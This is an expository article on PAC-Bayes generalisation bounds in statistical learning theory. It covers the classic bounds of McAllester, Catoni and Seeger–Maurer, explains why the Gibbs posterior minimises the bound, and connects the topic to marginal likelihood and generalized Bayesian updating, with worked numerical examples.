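# PAC-Bayes bounds for Gibbs posteriors: from empirical risk to population risk

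## Risk, priors and posteriors

PAC-Bayes bounds are inequalities in statistical learning theory that limit the average error, on new data, of predictors drawn at random from a probability distribution. That distribution may depend on the training data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's 1984 term for guarantees that hold up to a small error and with high probability. "Bayes" refers to the two distributions each bound uses, a prior and a posterior. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson gave a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator in 1997, and David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in 1998 and 1999. McAllester's results bound the error on new data in terms of the error on the training sample. Later authors proved bounds whose right-hand side does not include the sample error.

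### Empirical risk and population risk

A learner starts with a set Θ of predictors, such as all linear classifiers or all weight settings of one neural network. Each θ in Θ gives a prediction f_θ(x) for an input x. A loss function ℓ_θ(z) measures the error of that prediction on an example z = (x, y), where y is the correct label. In spam filtering, x is an e-mail, y records whether it is spam, and the 0-1 loss equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Regression usually uses the squared loss (y − f_θ(x))².

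Given n examples Z_1, …, Z_n, the empirical risk of θ is its average loss on them:

R_n(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ_θ(Z_i).

The population risk is the expected loss on a new example Z:

R(θ) = E[ℓ_θ(Z)].

A filter that misclassifies 300 of 10,000 e-mails has empirical risk 0.03. Its user cares about its population risk, which nobody can compute because nobody knows the distribution of future e-mails. To link the two, we usually assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are drawn independently from the same distribution as the new example. The average of R_n(θ) over samples then equals R(θ) for every fixed θ. If spammers change tactics after training, the assumption fails, and any guarantee that relies on it no longer holds.

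Theorists often compare a predictor with the best one available. If θ* minimises R over Θ, the excess risk of θ is R(θ) − R(θ*).

### From one predictor to a thousand

Take a loss with values in [0,1] and a predictor θ fixed before anyone sees the sample. Alquier (2024), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, bounds its risk in two steps. Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 controls an exponential average of the gap between the two risks: for every t > 0,

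E exp(tn[R(θ) − R_n(θ)]) ≤ exp(nt²/8).

Markov's inequality then turns the average into a probability. A non-negative random variable exceeds a level a with probability at most its mean divided by a, and applying this to the exponential above gives

P(R(θ) − R_n(θ) > s) ≤ exp(nt²/8 − nts).

The choice t = 4s makes the right-hand side smallest, namely exp(−2ns²). Setting this equal to a chosen failure probability δ and solving for s yields, with probability at least 1 − δ,

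R(θ) ≤ R_n(θ) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)),

where log is the natural logarithm. For a loss with values in [0,C], the square root picks up a factor C.

The running example has M = 1,000 predictors, n = 10,000 observations, a loss in [0,1] and δ = 0.05. For one fixed predictor, the square-root term is 0.0122, so an empirical risk of 0.10 would give an upper bound of about 0.112 on the population risk.

The guarantee no longer holds once the learner uses the sample to pick the predictor. Suppose that all 1,000 predictors guess a binary label by independent coin flips, so that each has population risk 0.5. Their empirical risks scatter around 0.5 with standard deviation 0.005. The smallest will typically be near 0.484, and this gap of 0.016 exceeds the bound of 0.0122. Any one predictor violates its bound with probability about 0.7%, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does so is above 99.9%,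 and a learner who minimises R_n picks the one with the largest violation. This does not contradict Hoeffding's inequality, because the empirical risk minimiser depends on the sample and the inequality applies only to a θ that does not.

The union bound repairs this. The probability that at least one of M events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

P(some θ has R(θ) − R_n(θ) > s) ≤ M exp(−2ns²).

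Solving for s as before gives a bound for all M predictors simultaneously, and therefore for whichever one the learner selects:

R(θ) ≤ R_n(θ) + √(log(M/δ)/(2n)) for every θ, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The bound now has an extra log M under the square root. In the example, this raises the margin from 0.0122 to 0.0223, which exceeds the coin-flippers' gap of 0.016. With a million predictors instead of a thousand, the margin would rise only to 0.0290.

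With infinitely many predictors, log M is infinite and the argument fails. Classical theory replaces log M with other measures of the size of Θ, such as the number of small balls needed to cover it. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, object that such measures are worst-case. They depend on the whole parameter space, including regions that a sensible learner never visits, and can become too large to be useful in models with more parameters than data points. PAC-Bayes bounds instead give the predictors unequal weights and penalize the learner for changing those weights.

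### Priors, posteriors and the KL divergence

The prior φ is a probability distribution on Θ that the learner fixes before seeing the data. It need not express a belief, and the bounds hold for any choice of prior, though a badly placed one makes them large. The posterior ρ is any distribution on Θ that may depend on the sample. The learner could obtain it from Bayes' rule, put all the probability on the empirical risk minimiser, spread a Gaussian around the trained weights of a network, or use the Gibbs posterior, which weights predictors exponentially by their empirical risk.

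The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. If ρ has a density dρ/dφ with respect to φ, then

KL(ρ‖φ) = ∫ log(dρ/dφ) dρ,

and if there is no such density the divergence is infinite. It is never negative, and it is zero only when ρ = φ. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since exchanging ρ and φ generally changes its value.

In the finite example, let φ be uniform, with weight 1/1,000 on each predictor. A posterior concentrated on a single predictor has divergence log 1,000 ≈ 6.91, which is the log M of the union bound. A posterior spread evenly over 100 predictors has divergence log 10 ≈ 2.30, and one equal to the prior has divergence zero. With a non-uniform prior, a posterior concentrated on θ has divergence log(1/φ(θ)), which is smaller for predictors with more prior weight. Because the weights must sum to 1, giving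 some predictors more weight leaves less for the others.

If the prior has a continuous density, the divergence of a point mass from it is infinite. PAC-Bayes theory therefore replaces the single predictor θ with a distribution ρ over predictors, which makes the word "risk" ambiguous.

### Three risks for one posterior

A learner can predict with a posterior ρ in several ways, each with its own risk. One is to draw a single θ from ρ and use it for every future input. Its risk R(θ) is random even given the sample, because it depends on the draw. Another is to draw a new θ for each input, which gives a randomised predictor with risk ∫R dρ, the average of R over ρ. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) describes this predictor as the one behind classical PAC-Bayes. The learner can also average the predictions, using f_ρ(x) = ∫f_θ(x) ρ(dθ), which has risk R(f_ρ).

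Classical PAC-Bayes theory and nearly everything that follows concern the average risk ∫R dρ. How it compares with R(f_ρ), the risk of the averaged predictor, depends on the loss. For a convex loss, Jensen's inequality gives R(f_ρ) ≤ ∫R dρ, so a bound on the average risk also covers the averaged predictor. For squared loss, the difference is the variance of f_θ(X) under ρ, averaged over inputs X, so averaging helps most when the predictors disagree.

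In classification under the 0-1 loss, the learner takes a majority vote instead of averaging predictions, because an average of 0s and 1s is usually neither 0 nor 1. If three classifiers each err on a separate tenth of the inputs, their average risk is 0.1 and the vote never errs. If a different pair of the three errs on each of three separate tenths, the average risk is 0.2 and the vote's risk is 0.3. The vote's risk is at most twice the average, because the vote errs only where classifiers with at least half the weight under ρ err.

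The single draw is closer to practice, where people usually deploy one fixed model. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) mainly criticizes the classical bounds for giving no guarantee for one particular predictor. Markov's inequality gives a weak guarantee for a random draw, whose risk exceeds ten times the average with probability at most one in ten. Other work bounds the risk of the draw directly, with high probability over the sample and the draw jointly. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) traces these "disintegrated" bounds to Catoni (2007) and to Blanchard and Fleuret (2007). Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalization Bounds* that each disintegrated bound holds only for a particular posterior, whereas many bounds on the average risk hold for all posteriors simultaneously.

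### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

That simultaneous validity comes from a single identity. Let h be a real function on Θ for which ∫exp(h) dφ is finite. Then

log ∫exp(h) dφ = sup over ρ of { ∫h dρ − KL(ρ‖φ) },

where ρ ranges over the distributions for which the difference makes sense. Alquier finds the case of finite Θ in an exercise in Kullback's 1959 book and credits the general case to Donsker and Varadhan in 1976.

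For bounded h the proof is short. Define a new distribution φ_h by tilting the prior towards large values of h:

dφ_h/dφ = exp(h) / ∫exp(h) dφ.

For any ρ with a density with respect to φ, the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(ρ‖φ_h) = KL(ρ‖φ) − ∫h dρ + log ∫exp(h) dφ.

The left-hand side is at least zero, and it equals zero exactly when ρ = φ_h. Therefore ∫h dρ − KL(ρ‖φ) ≤ log ∫exp(h) dφ for every ρ, and φ_h attains the supremum. For unbounded h, we can truncate h at a high level, apply the result and let the level grow. This extension matters for unbounded losses, and Hellström and colleagues state the formula in a form that includes unbounded h.

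Two points are enough to check the formula by hand. Let Θ = {a, b} with prior weight 1/2 on each, and let h(a) = 0 and h(b) = log 3. The prior average of exp(h) is (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the left-hand side is log 2 ≈ 0.693. The tilted distribution φ_h puts weight 1/4 on a and 3/4 on b.

| Weight of ρ on b | ∫h dρ | KL(ρ‖φ) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| 1/2 | 0.549 | 0 | 0.549 |
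| 3/4 | 0.824 | 0.131 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 1.099 | 0.693 | 0.405 |

Putting all the weight on b gives the largest average of h but also too large a divergence. The average of h minus the divergence is largest when b has weight 3/4, where it equals log 2, as expected.

In a learning problem, h is typically a multiple of R − R_n, which depends on the sample. Because the prior φ does not depend on the sample, Hoeffding's inequality can control the average of exp(h) under φ, just as it did for one fixed predictor. The formula then bounds ∫h dρ for every ρ, including one that the learner selects after looking at the data. It also recovers the log M term of the union bound. If the prior is uniform on M predictors and ρ puts all its mass on one of them, θ, the formula gives h(θ) ≤ log M + log((1/M) Σ exp(h)), where log M accounts for choosing among the M predictors.

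### Certificates, rates and two meanings of "holds"

An empirical bound has a right-hand side that the learner can compute from the sample. It yields a certificate, and Alquier gives the example of a risk of at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99. Such a number leaves open whether more data would lower it, or whether some other predictor in Θ is much better. A population-risk bound, also called an oracle bound, addresses those questions. It has the form

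R(chosen predictor) ≤ inf R + r_n(δ),

with a remainder r_n(δ) that shrinks as n grows. The learner cannot evaluate the right-hand side, because R is unknown, but the speed at which r_n(δ) falls gives the rate of learning.

In the finite example, a bound in terms of the empirical risk leads to one in terms of the best predictor's population risk. Let θ̂ minimise R_n over the 1,000 predictors, and split δ = 0.05 into two halves. With the first half, the union bound gives R(θ̂) ≤ R_n(θ̂) + 0.0230. Since θ̂ minimises R_n, we also have R_n(θ̂) ≤ R_n(θ*), where θ* is the predictor with the lowest population risk. Because θ* does not depend on the sample, we can use the second half for Hoeffding's inequality in the opposite direction, which gives R_n(θ*) ≤ R(θ*) + 0.0136. Together these give R(θ̂) ≤ R(θ*) + 0.0366 with probability at least 0.95.

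Bounds also differ in how they treat the randomness of the sample. A high-probability bound holds for at least a fraction 1 − δ of samples, whereas a bound in expectation limits the average of ∫R dρ over all samples. Hellström and colleagues consider high-probability bounds arguably more relevant in practice, where there is only one training set. Bounds in expectation are often much easier to prove, so Alquier states most oracle bounds in expectation. If Markov's inequality is the only tool, converting a bound in expectation to a high-probability bound multiplies it by 1/δ. At δ = 0.05 that factor is 20, so an expected excess risk of 0.01 guarantees only that the excess risk is at most 0.2 with probability at least 0.95. The Hoeffding bound depends on δ only through log(1/δ), which is about 3 at δ = 0.05.

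## The classic bound for bounded losses

The earliest PAC-Bayes theorems are empirical bounds that hold with high probability. They grew out of David MacKay's suggestion that a Bayesian model's generalisation is linked to its evidence, the probability it gives the observed data before any fitting. According to Shawe-Taylor, in *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997) made the first formal link in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*. Their bound depended on the dimension of the parameter space and the volume of a sphere that fits inside the version space, which is the set of predictors that make no error on the sample.

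### McAllester's square-root bounds

McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, replaced the sphere with an arbitrary prior. His simplest result concerns a countable set of predictors with prior weights φ(θ) and a loss in [0,1]. With probability at least 1 − δ, every θ satisfies

R(θ) ≤ R_n(θ) + √([log(1/φ(θ)) + log(1/δ)]/(2n)).

The proof is a union bound that allows predictor θ a failure probability of δφ(θ), rather than allowing each of M predictors the same δ/M. The probabilities δφ(θ) still sum to δ.

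Under a continuous prior, this right-hand side is infinite. McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, solved this problem by bounding the average risk of a posterior. In the form that Alquier gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

∫R dρ ≤ ∫R_n dρ + √([KL(ρ‖φ) + log(1/δ) + (5/2) log n + 8]/(2n − 1)).

McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, reduced (5/2) log n + 8 to log n + 2, using a shorter argument that he credits to Robert Schapire. The argument starts from the inequality E exp((2n − 1)[R(θ) − R_n(θ)]²) ≤ 4n for a fixed θ, and the logarithm of 4n produces the extra terms.

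In the running example, with 1,000 predictors, 10,000 observations and δ = 0.05, let ρ put all its mass on one predictor. The margin between the two risks is 0.0452 with the 1999 constants and 0.0325 with the 2003 constants. The union bound gave 0.0223, and most of the difference comes from the log n terms.

### Catoni's linear bound and its proof

Olivier Catoni proved a bound without a square root in a 2003 preprint. Let the loss take values in [0,C], and fix a number β > 0 and a prior φ before seeing the sample. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

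∫R dρ ≤ ∫R_n dρ + βC²/(8n) + [KL(ρ‖φ) + log(1/δ)]/β for all ρ simultaneously.

The proof takes four steps. It starts with one fixed predictor, for which Hoeffding's inequality with t = β/n gives

E exp(β[R(θ) − R_n(θ)]) ≤ exp(β²C²/(8n)).

Only this step of the proof needs a bounded loss and independent examples. Holland points out in *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* that when the loss is unbounded, the empirical risk need not concentrate around the population risk, so results of this kind do not extend directly to that case.

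Next, we average both sides over θ drawn from the prior. The exponential is never negative, so Tonelli's theorem lets us exchange the average over θ with the expectation over samples:

E ∫exp(β[R − R_n]) dφ ≤ exp(β²C²/(8n)).

We then change the measure from φ to ρ. The Donsker–Varadhan formula with h = β(R − R_n) rewrites the inner integral as the exponential of a supremum, which gives

E exp( sup over ρ of { β∫(R − R_n) dρ − KL(ρ‖φ) } − β²C²/(8n) ) ≤ 1.

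Finally, Markov's inequality shows that the exponential inside this expectation exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. On all other samples its exponent is at most log(1/δ), so every ρ satisfies

β∫(R − R_n) dρ − KL(ρ‖φ) − β²C²/(8n) ≤ log(1/δ).

Dividing by β and rearranging gives the bound.

The change of measure makes the result hold for all posteriors. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, stresses that the supremum over ρ stands inside the expectation over samples. Therefore, outside a single set of bad samples with probability at most δ, the inequality holds for every ρ. A learner can look at the data, try many posteriors and report the one with the smallest bound, without raising the failure probability above δ.

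Unlike the posterior, the prior φ must be the same for every sample. The exchange of integrals requires this because Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a θ that does not depend on the data. The thousand coin-flipping predictors show how the bound can fail with a data-dependent prior. If the learner uses the point mass on the empirical risk minimiser as both prior and posterior, the divergence is zero, and the best β would give a margin of 0.0122, the same as for one fixed predictor. The minimiser's typical gap of 0.016 exceeds that margin, so the claimed bound fails.

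### Choosing β

The two added terms pull β in opposite directions, since βC²/(8n) grows with β and the other term shrinks. In the running example, a posterior concentrated on one predictor has divergence log M, and the margin is β/(8n) + log(M/δ)/β. The best choice is β = √(8n log(M/δ)) ≈ 890. Both terms then equal 0.0111, and their sum is

√(log(M/δ)/(2n)) ≈ 0.0223,

exactly the margin of the union bound. The learner can compute this β in advance, because under a uniform prior the divergence is log M whichever predictor the data favour.

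The linear bound improves on the union bound when the posterior is more spread out. A posterior spread evenly over 100 of the predictors has divergence log 10, and with β still at 890, its margin is 0.0171. Its bound is therefore lower than that of the best single predictor if the average empirical risk of the 100 predictors exceeds the minimum by less than 0.0052. McAllester made the same point about mixtures of decision trees, where a posterior may cover exponentially many trees with similar error rates.

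For this wider posterior, β = 651 would have been better still, with a margin of 0.0163, but a learner can claim that margin only by fixing β = 651 before seeing the data. Markov's inequality gives a different set of bad samples for each β, so a sample outside the bad set for 890 may lie inside the one for 651. A learner who tries every β and keeps the smallest bound needs a sample outside all of these sets, and the proof does not limit the probability of their union to δ.

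The repair is another union bound. The learner lists finitely many values of β in advance and allows each an equal share of δ, which replaces log(1/δ) with log(k/δ) for a list of k values. Alquier compares two lists:

- The integers from 1 to n add log n to the complexity term. For a single predictor in the running example, this raises the margin from 0.0223 to 0.0309.
- The powers of e between 1 and n, a grid that John Langford and Rich Caruana used in 2002, number only ten when n = 10,000. They add log 10 ≈ 2.30, and the margin is 0.0248.

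The wide spacing of the geometric grid loosens the bound only slightly, because some grid value lies within a factor √e of the best β, and an error of that size raises the margin by at most 13%. The range is also wide enough for most purposes. For a loss in [0,1], the best β is 4n times the resulting margin, so a grid that stops at n covers margins up to about 1/4. The number of grid values grows like log n, so the added term grows like log log n. McAllester's square-root bound needs no β but contains a log n term, so the geometric grid gives the smaller bound for large samples.

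For the posterior over 100 predictors, a grid still gives a larger margin (0.0206) than the single value 890 (0.0171). A grid is worth using when the learner cannot predict even the rough size of the divergence, as is common with continuous parameters.

### The Seeger–Maurer bound

The bounds so far add the same margin whether the empirical risk is 0.5 or zero, which makes them looser than necessary when the risk is small. Under the 0-1 loss, the variance of the loss is 0.25 for a predictor that errs half the time and 0.0099 for one that errs on 1% of examples, but Hoeffding's inequality gives the same worst-case bound for both.

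A sharper bound measures the gap between the two risks as a divergence between coins. For coins that land heads with probabilities p and q, the KL divergence is

kl(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For a loss in [0,1] and n ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

kl(∫R_n dρ ‖ ∫R dρ) ≤ [KL(ρ‖φ) + log(2√n/δ)]/n.

Langford and Seeger proved a first version of this bound in 2001. In *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, Seeger (2002) gave a simpler proof for the 0-1 loss, with n + 1 in place of 2√n. In *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, Maurer (2013) proved the version above, although the text dates from 2004.

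The proof has the same structure as Catoni's, but it starts from a different exponential moment. For a fixed θ, Maurer shows that

E exp(n·kl(R_n(θ)‖R(θ))) ≤ 2√n.

He first proves that, among losses in [0,1] with a given mean, the expectation is largest for a loss that is always 0 or 1, and then bounds the resulting binomial sum with Stirling's formula. After the change of measure and Markov's inequality, we can replace the average divergence with the divergence between the averages because kl is convex.

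To obtain a number, we look for the largest q whose divergence from the observed empirical risk stays within the right-hand side, which we can call b. Seeger does this with Newton's method. Pinsker's inequality, kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)², gives a cruder explicit answer, a margin of √(b/2). This is McAllester's bound with better constants. Near p = 0, however, Pinsker's inequality discards almost everything. If the empirical risk is exactly zero, then

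kl(0‖q) = −log(1 − q) ≥ q,

so q is at most b itself. Since b is of order 1/n when the divergence is fixed, the margin is then of order 1/n instead of 1/√n.

In the running example with one selected predictor, b = 0.00152. The margins are as follows.

| Empirical risk | Seeger–Maurer | Square root, from Pinsker | Linear, β = 890 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0015 | 0.0276 | 0.0223 |
| 0.01 | 0.0065 | 0.0276 | 0.0223 |
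| 0.10 | 0.0173 | 0.0276 | 0.0223 |
| 0.50 | 0.0275 | 0.0276 | 0.0223 |

At zero empirical risk, the Seeger–Maurer margin is about one eighteenth of the square-root margin. Above an empirical risk of about 0.19, the linear bound is the smallest of the three because it has no log(2√n) term. However, this comparison favours the linear bound, since β = 890 is the best choice for this divergence.

A formula that Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin derived in 2013 shows how the rate changes in between:

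∫R dρ ≤ ∫R_n dρ + √(2b ∫R_n dρ) + 2b.

This bound follows from the inequality kl(p‖q) ≥ (q − p)²/(2q), valid for p < q. The square-root term dominates when the empirical risk is well above b and vanishes when the empirical risk is zero.

The linear form is not itself to blame for the large margins near zero. In his 2007 monograph, Catoni replaced Hoeffding's inequality with the exact exponential moment of a coin flip. One consequence, for a loss in [0,1], is

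∫R dρ ≤ (β/n)/(1 − exp(−β/n)) · { ∫R_n dρ + [KL(ρ‖φ) + log(1/δ)]/β }.

With zero empirical risk and β = n, the running example has a margin of 0.0016, close to the Seeger–Maurer value. The change also tightens the bound at moderate error rates. For one fixed classifier with an error rate of 0.2 on 1,000 examples, Catoni obtains an upper bound of 0.2402 at 99% confidence, compared with 0.248 from Hoeffding's inequality.

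*PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality* (2019) ranks Maurer's version among the tightest generalisation bounds then known. Maurer examined whether the term log(2√n) could be removed. For a 0-1 loss with risk strictly between 0 and 1, his exponential moment is at least √n, so his method of proof always leaves a term of at least log √n. He considers Markov's inequality the loosest step in the proof. In practice, the term matters less as models grow, because the divergence of the posterior from the prior usually becomes much larger than log n.

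### What the divergence costs in d dimensions

With continuous parameters, the size of all these bounds depends mainly on KL(ρ‖φ). Let the prior be a Gaussian on d parameters with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every direction, and let the posterior be a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s in every direction. Then

KL(ρ‖φ) = ‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)[s²/σ² + log(σ²/s²) − 1].

The term ‖m‖²/(2σ²) comes from moving the centre, and the rest of the divergence comes from narrowing the distribution. Moving one parameter by one prior standard deviation adds 0.5 to the divergence, and narrowing its distribution to a tenth of the prior width adds 1.81. If the learner does both for all d parameters, the divergence is about 2.31d. The next table shows the effect on the linear bound with n = 10,000, C = 1 and δ = 0.05, using the best β for each row.

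| Parameters d | KL(ρ‖φ) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 231 | 0.108 |
| 1,000 | 2,308 | 0.340 |
| 10,000 | 23,076 | 1.074 |

The bound in the last row is above 1, so it gives no information about a risk in [0,1]. This happens once the divergence reaches about 2n, which here is at roughly 8,700 parameters.

Keeping s equal to σ would remove the cost of narrowing, but predictors drawn from such a wide posterior would usually fit the sample badly. Alquier makes the trade-off explicit for a loss that changes by at most L times the distance between two parameter vectors. In that case,

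∫R_n dρ ≤ R_n(m) + Ls√d.

With s = σ/√n, the additional empirical risk is Lσ√(d/n) and the divergence is at most ‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2) log n. The second term contributes (log n)/2 per parameter, or 4.6 when n = 10,000. If ‖m‖ is below a limit fixed in advance, the margin is of order √(d log n/n).

This calculation assumes that the loss may be equally sensitive in every direction. Where the empirical risk hardly changes around m, the posterior can stay wide without fitting the data much worse, which is why flat minima lead to smaller bounds. A direction in which the posterior equals the prior adds nothing to the divergence. Seeger used Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions and have infinitely many dimensions. His posteriors differ from the prior only through the function's values at the n training inputs, so the divergence reduces to one between two n-dimensional Gaussians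 and is finite.

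## Why the Gibbs posterior minimises the bound

Catoni's linear bound holds for every posterior simultaneously, so a learner can look for the one with the smallest right-hand side. The terms βC²/(8n) and log(1/δ)/β do not involve ρ. For a fixed β, it remains to minimise

∫R_n dρ + KL(ρ‖φ)/β.

On its own, the first term would put all the weight on an empirical risk minimiser, and the second would leave the prior unchanged. The Gibbs posterior Π_n strikes the best balance. It reweights each predictor by an exponential of its empirical risk:

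dΠ_n/dφ = exp(−βR_n) / ∫exp(−βR_n) dφ.

If we write β = ωn, the exponent is −ω times the sum of the n losses, so the learning rate ω is the weight on each observation's loss.

This is the tilted distribution of the Donsker–Varadhan formula with h = −βR_n. Dividing the identity from the proof of that formula by β gives, for any ρ with a finite divergence from the prior,

∫R_n dρ + KL(ρ‖φ)/β = −(1/β) log ∫exp(−βR_n) dφ + KL(ρ‖Π_n)/β.

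On the right-hand side, only the last term depends on ρ, and it is zero only when ρ = Π_n. The minimiser is therefore unique, and with probability at least 1 − δ its average risk satisfies

∫R dΠ_n ≤ −(1/β) log ∫exp(−βR_n) dφ + βC²/(8n) + log(1/δ)/β.

### Three predictors at three temperatures

Suppose Θ contains three predictors with empirical risks 0.10, 0.12 and 0.30, and the prior gives each a weight of 1/3. The last two columns show the same objective for two simpler choices of ρ.

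| β | Gibbs weights | ∫R_n dΠ_n | KL/β | Minimum | Prior | Best predictor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.357, 0.350, 0.293 | 0.1655 | 0.0039 | 0.1694 | 0.1733 | 1.1986 |
| 50 | 0.731, 0.269, 0.00003 | 0.1054 | 0.0103 | 0.1157 | 0.1733 | 0.1220 |
| 890 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.1000 | 0.0012 | 0.1012 | 0.1733 | 0.1012 |

At β = 1 the posterior is still close to the prior. As β falls to zero, the weights tend to the prior weights and the minimum tends to 0.1733, the prior average of the empirical risk. At β = 890 the second predictor has a weight of about 2 in 100 million. As β grows without limit, Π_n tends to the prior restricted to the empirical risk minimisers, and the minimum tends to the lowest empirical risk. If the second predictor also had an empirical risk of 0.10, the weight of each of the two would tend to one half.

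The middle row shows why the learner should spread the weight. Compared with a point mass on the best predictor, keeping 27% of the weight on the second predictor raises the average empirical risk by 0.0054 but lowers the penalty by 0.0117.

### What the log-integral rewards

The minimum depends on the data only through the integral of exp(−βR_n) over the prior. For a non-negative loss, we can write exp(−βx) as the integral of β exp(−βr) over all r above x, which gives

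∫exp(−βR_n) dφ = ∫₀^∞ β exp(−βr) φ(R_n ≤ r) dr.

If the predictors with empirical risk at most r have prior mass p = φ(R_n ≤ r), the minimum is at most r + log(1/p)/β. When a single predictor accounts for all of that mass, this is the upper bound Alquier gives for finite Θ. The minimum is at least the lowest empirical risk, and it is close to that value when most of the prior mass is on predictors whose empirical risk is nearly the lowest.

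A tenfold increase in prior mass thus offsets an increase of log(10)/β in empirical risk, which is 0.0026 at β = 890. In the running example of 1,000 predictors with a uniform prior, if one predictor has empirical risk 0.10 and the rest have 0.50, the minimum is 0.1078. If instead 200 predictors have empirical risk 0.102 and the rest have 0.50, the minimum is 0.1038. The bound is lower in the second case even though the best predictors there have higher empirical risk.

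In *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) use this integral to judge features before training. They study features that are available in training but not at prediction time, such as a biopsy result that helps to train an image classifier. They compare an idealised Gibbs posterior that still uses the extra features at prediction time with one that never uses them. At equal β and δ, the posterior with the larger integral has the smaller upper bound on its risk, and computing the integrals requires only averages over the priors. But the comparison ranks only the bounds, and the true risks may be in the opposite order. A real learner must also predict without the extra features, so it may lose some of the advantage.

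### The integral as an average over temperatures

Write F_n(b) = −log ∫exp(−bR_n) dφ, so that F_n(0) = 0. For a bounded loss we can differentiate inside the integral:

F_n′(b) = ∫R_n exp(−bR_n) dφ / ∫exp(−bR_n) dφ.

The right-hand side is the mean of R_n under the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature b. Calling this mean m(b) and integrating from 0 to β gives

−log ∫exp(−βR_n) dφ = ∫₀^β m(b) db.

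Dividing by β shows that the minimum of the objective is the average of m(b) over inverse temperatures b from 0 to β. For the three predictors, m(b) falls from 0.1733 at b = 0 to 0.1222 at b = 10 and 0.1054 at b = 50. Its average from b = 0 to b = 50 is 0.1157, as in the table.

The derivative of m(b) is minus the variance of R_n under the same posterior, so m(b) never increases. Its average is therefore at least its final value m(β), and the difference is exactly KL(Π_n‖φ)/β. If the prior already puts most of its weight on predictors with low empirical risk, m(0) is small and the mean can fall only a little, so the divergence stays small. The identity is also useful numerically, because a sampler can estimate each m(b) even when it cannot estimate the integral directly.

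### Log loss and the marginal likelihood

Suppose each θ specifies a probability model and the loss is the log loss, −log p_θ(y | x). Then nR_n(θ) is minus the log-likelihood of the sample. At ω = 1, or β = n, exp(−βR_n) is the likelihood, so the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian posterior. Its normalising integral is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed labels after averaging over the prior. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) conclude in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* that minimising the PAC-Bayes bound is the same as maximising the marginal likelihood.

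For one model with one prior, the marginal likelihood is a fixed number, so the equivalence is useful for comparing models. Suppose ten coin flips, in a given order, include seven heads. A model that contains only the fair coin gives this sequence probability 1/1,024. A model with a uniform prior on the probability of heads gives it 1/1,320, even though the model includes a coin with heads probability 0.7, which gives it about 1/450. The minimum of n∫R_n dρ + KL(ρ‖φ) is 6.93 for the first model and 7.19 for the second, because the second model's divergence is larger than its improvement in fit. Bayesian statisticians call this trade-off Occam's razor. To make the bound valid for whichever model the learner selects, Alquier gives model j a weight p(j) in advance, which adds log(1/p(j)) to the divergence. Equal weights leave the ranking unchanged.

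The equivalence has two restrictions. First, the log loss is generally unbounded, so Germain and colleagues initially exclude parameters whose log loss leaves a fixed interval, and then prove separate bounds for some unbounded losses. Second, at β = n the term βC²/(8n) equals C²/8 at every sample size, so the linear bound never approaches the risk. Germain and colleagues point out the same problem, with a larger constant, and show that β = √n removes it. But with n = 10,000, that choice gives each observation one hundredth of its ordinary weight, so the minimiser is no longer the ordinary posterior.

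### Updating beliefs with a loss

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, derive the Gibbs posterior without a generalisation bound. They start from a quantity defined by a loss, such as the median, which minimises the expected absolute error. A statistician may hold prior beliefs about a population's median without having a model for the whole population, and they ask how data should change those beliefs. Their main requirement is coherence, meaning that updating on one observation and then another must give the same result as updating on both together. They represent the update as the minimiser of an expected loss plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. They prove that, within a broad class of divergences, coherence requires the penalty to be the KL divergence, which makes the update the Gibbs posterior.

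They regard PAC-Bayes theory as complementary because they think minimising an upper bound does not by itself justify a distribution as a statement of belief. The two approaches also conflict over β. Coherence requires every observation to have the same weight ω, whatever the final sample size, but the β that minimises the linear bound for a fixed divergence grows like √n, so ω shrinks like 1/√n. A learner who retunes β in this way as data arrive has to reweight the old observations, which violates coherence.

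McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) argue in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* that a Gibbs posterior is a belief only in a special case. They show that a loss-based posterior comes from Bayes' rule if and only if the loss is a multiple of a negative log-likelihood, up to a term that depends only on the data. Their test is whether the integral of exp(−ω × loss) over possible observations is the same for every θ. For binary labels, this integral is a sum over the two labels. Under the 0-1 loss the sum is always 1 + exp(−ω), so the Gibbs posterior for that loss is Bayesian. It belongs to a model in which noise flips each predicted label with probability 1/(1 + exp(ω)). The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, fails the test because the sum changes with the predicted score.

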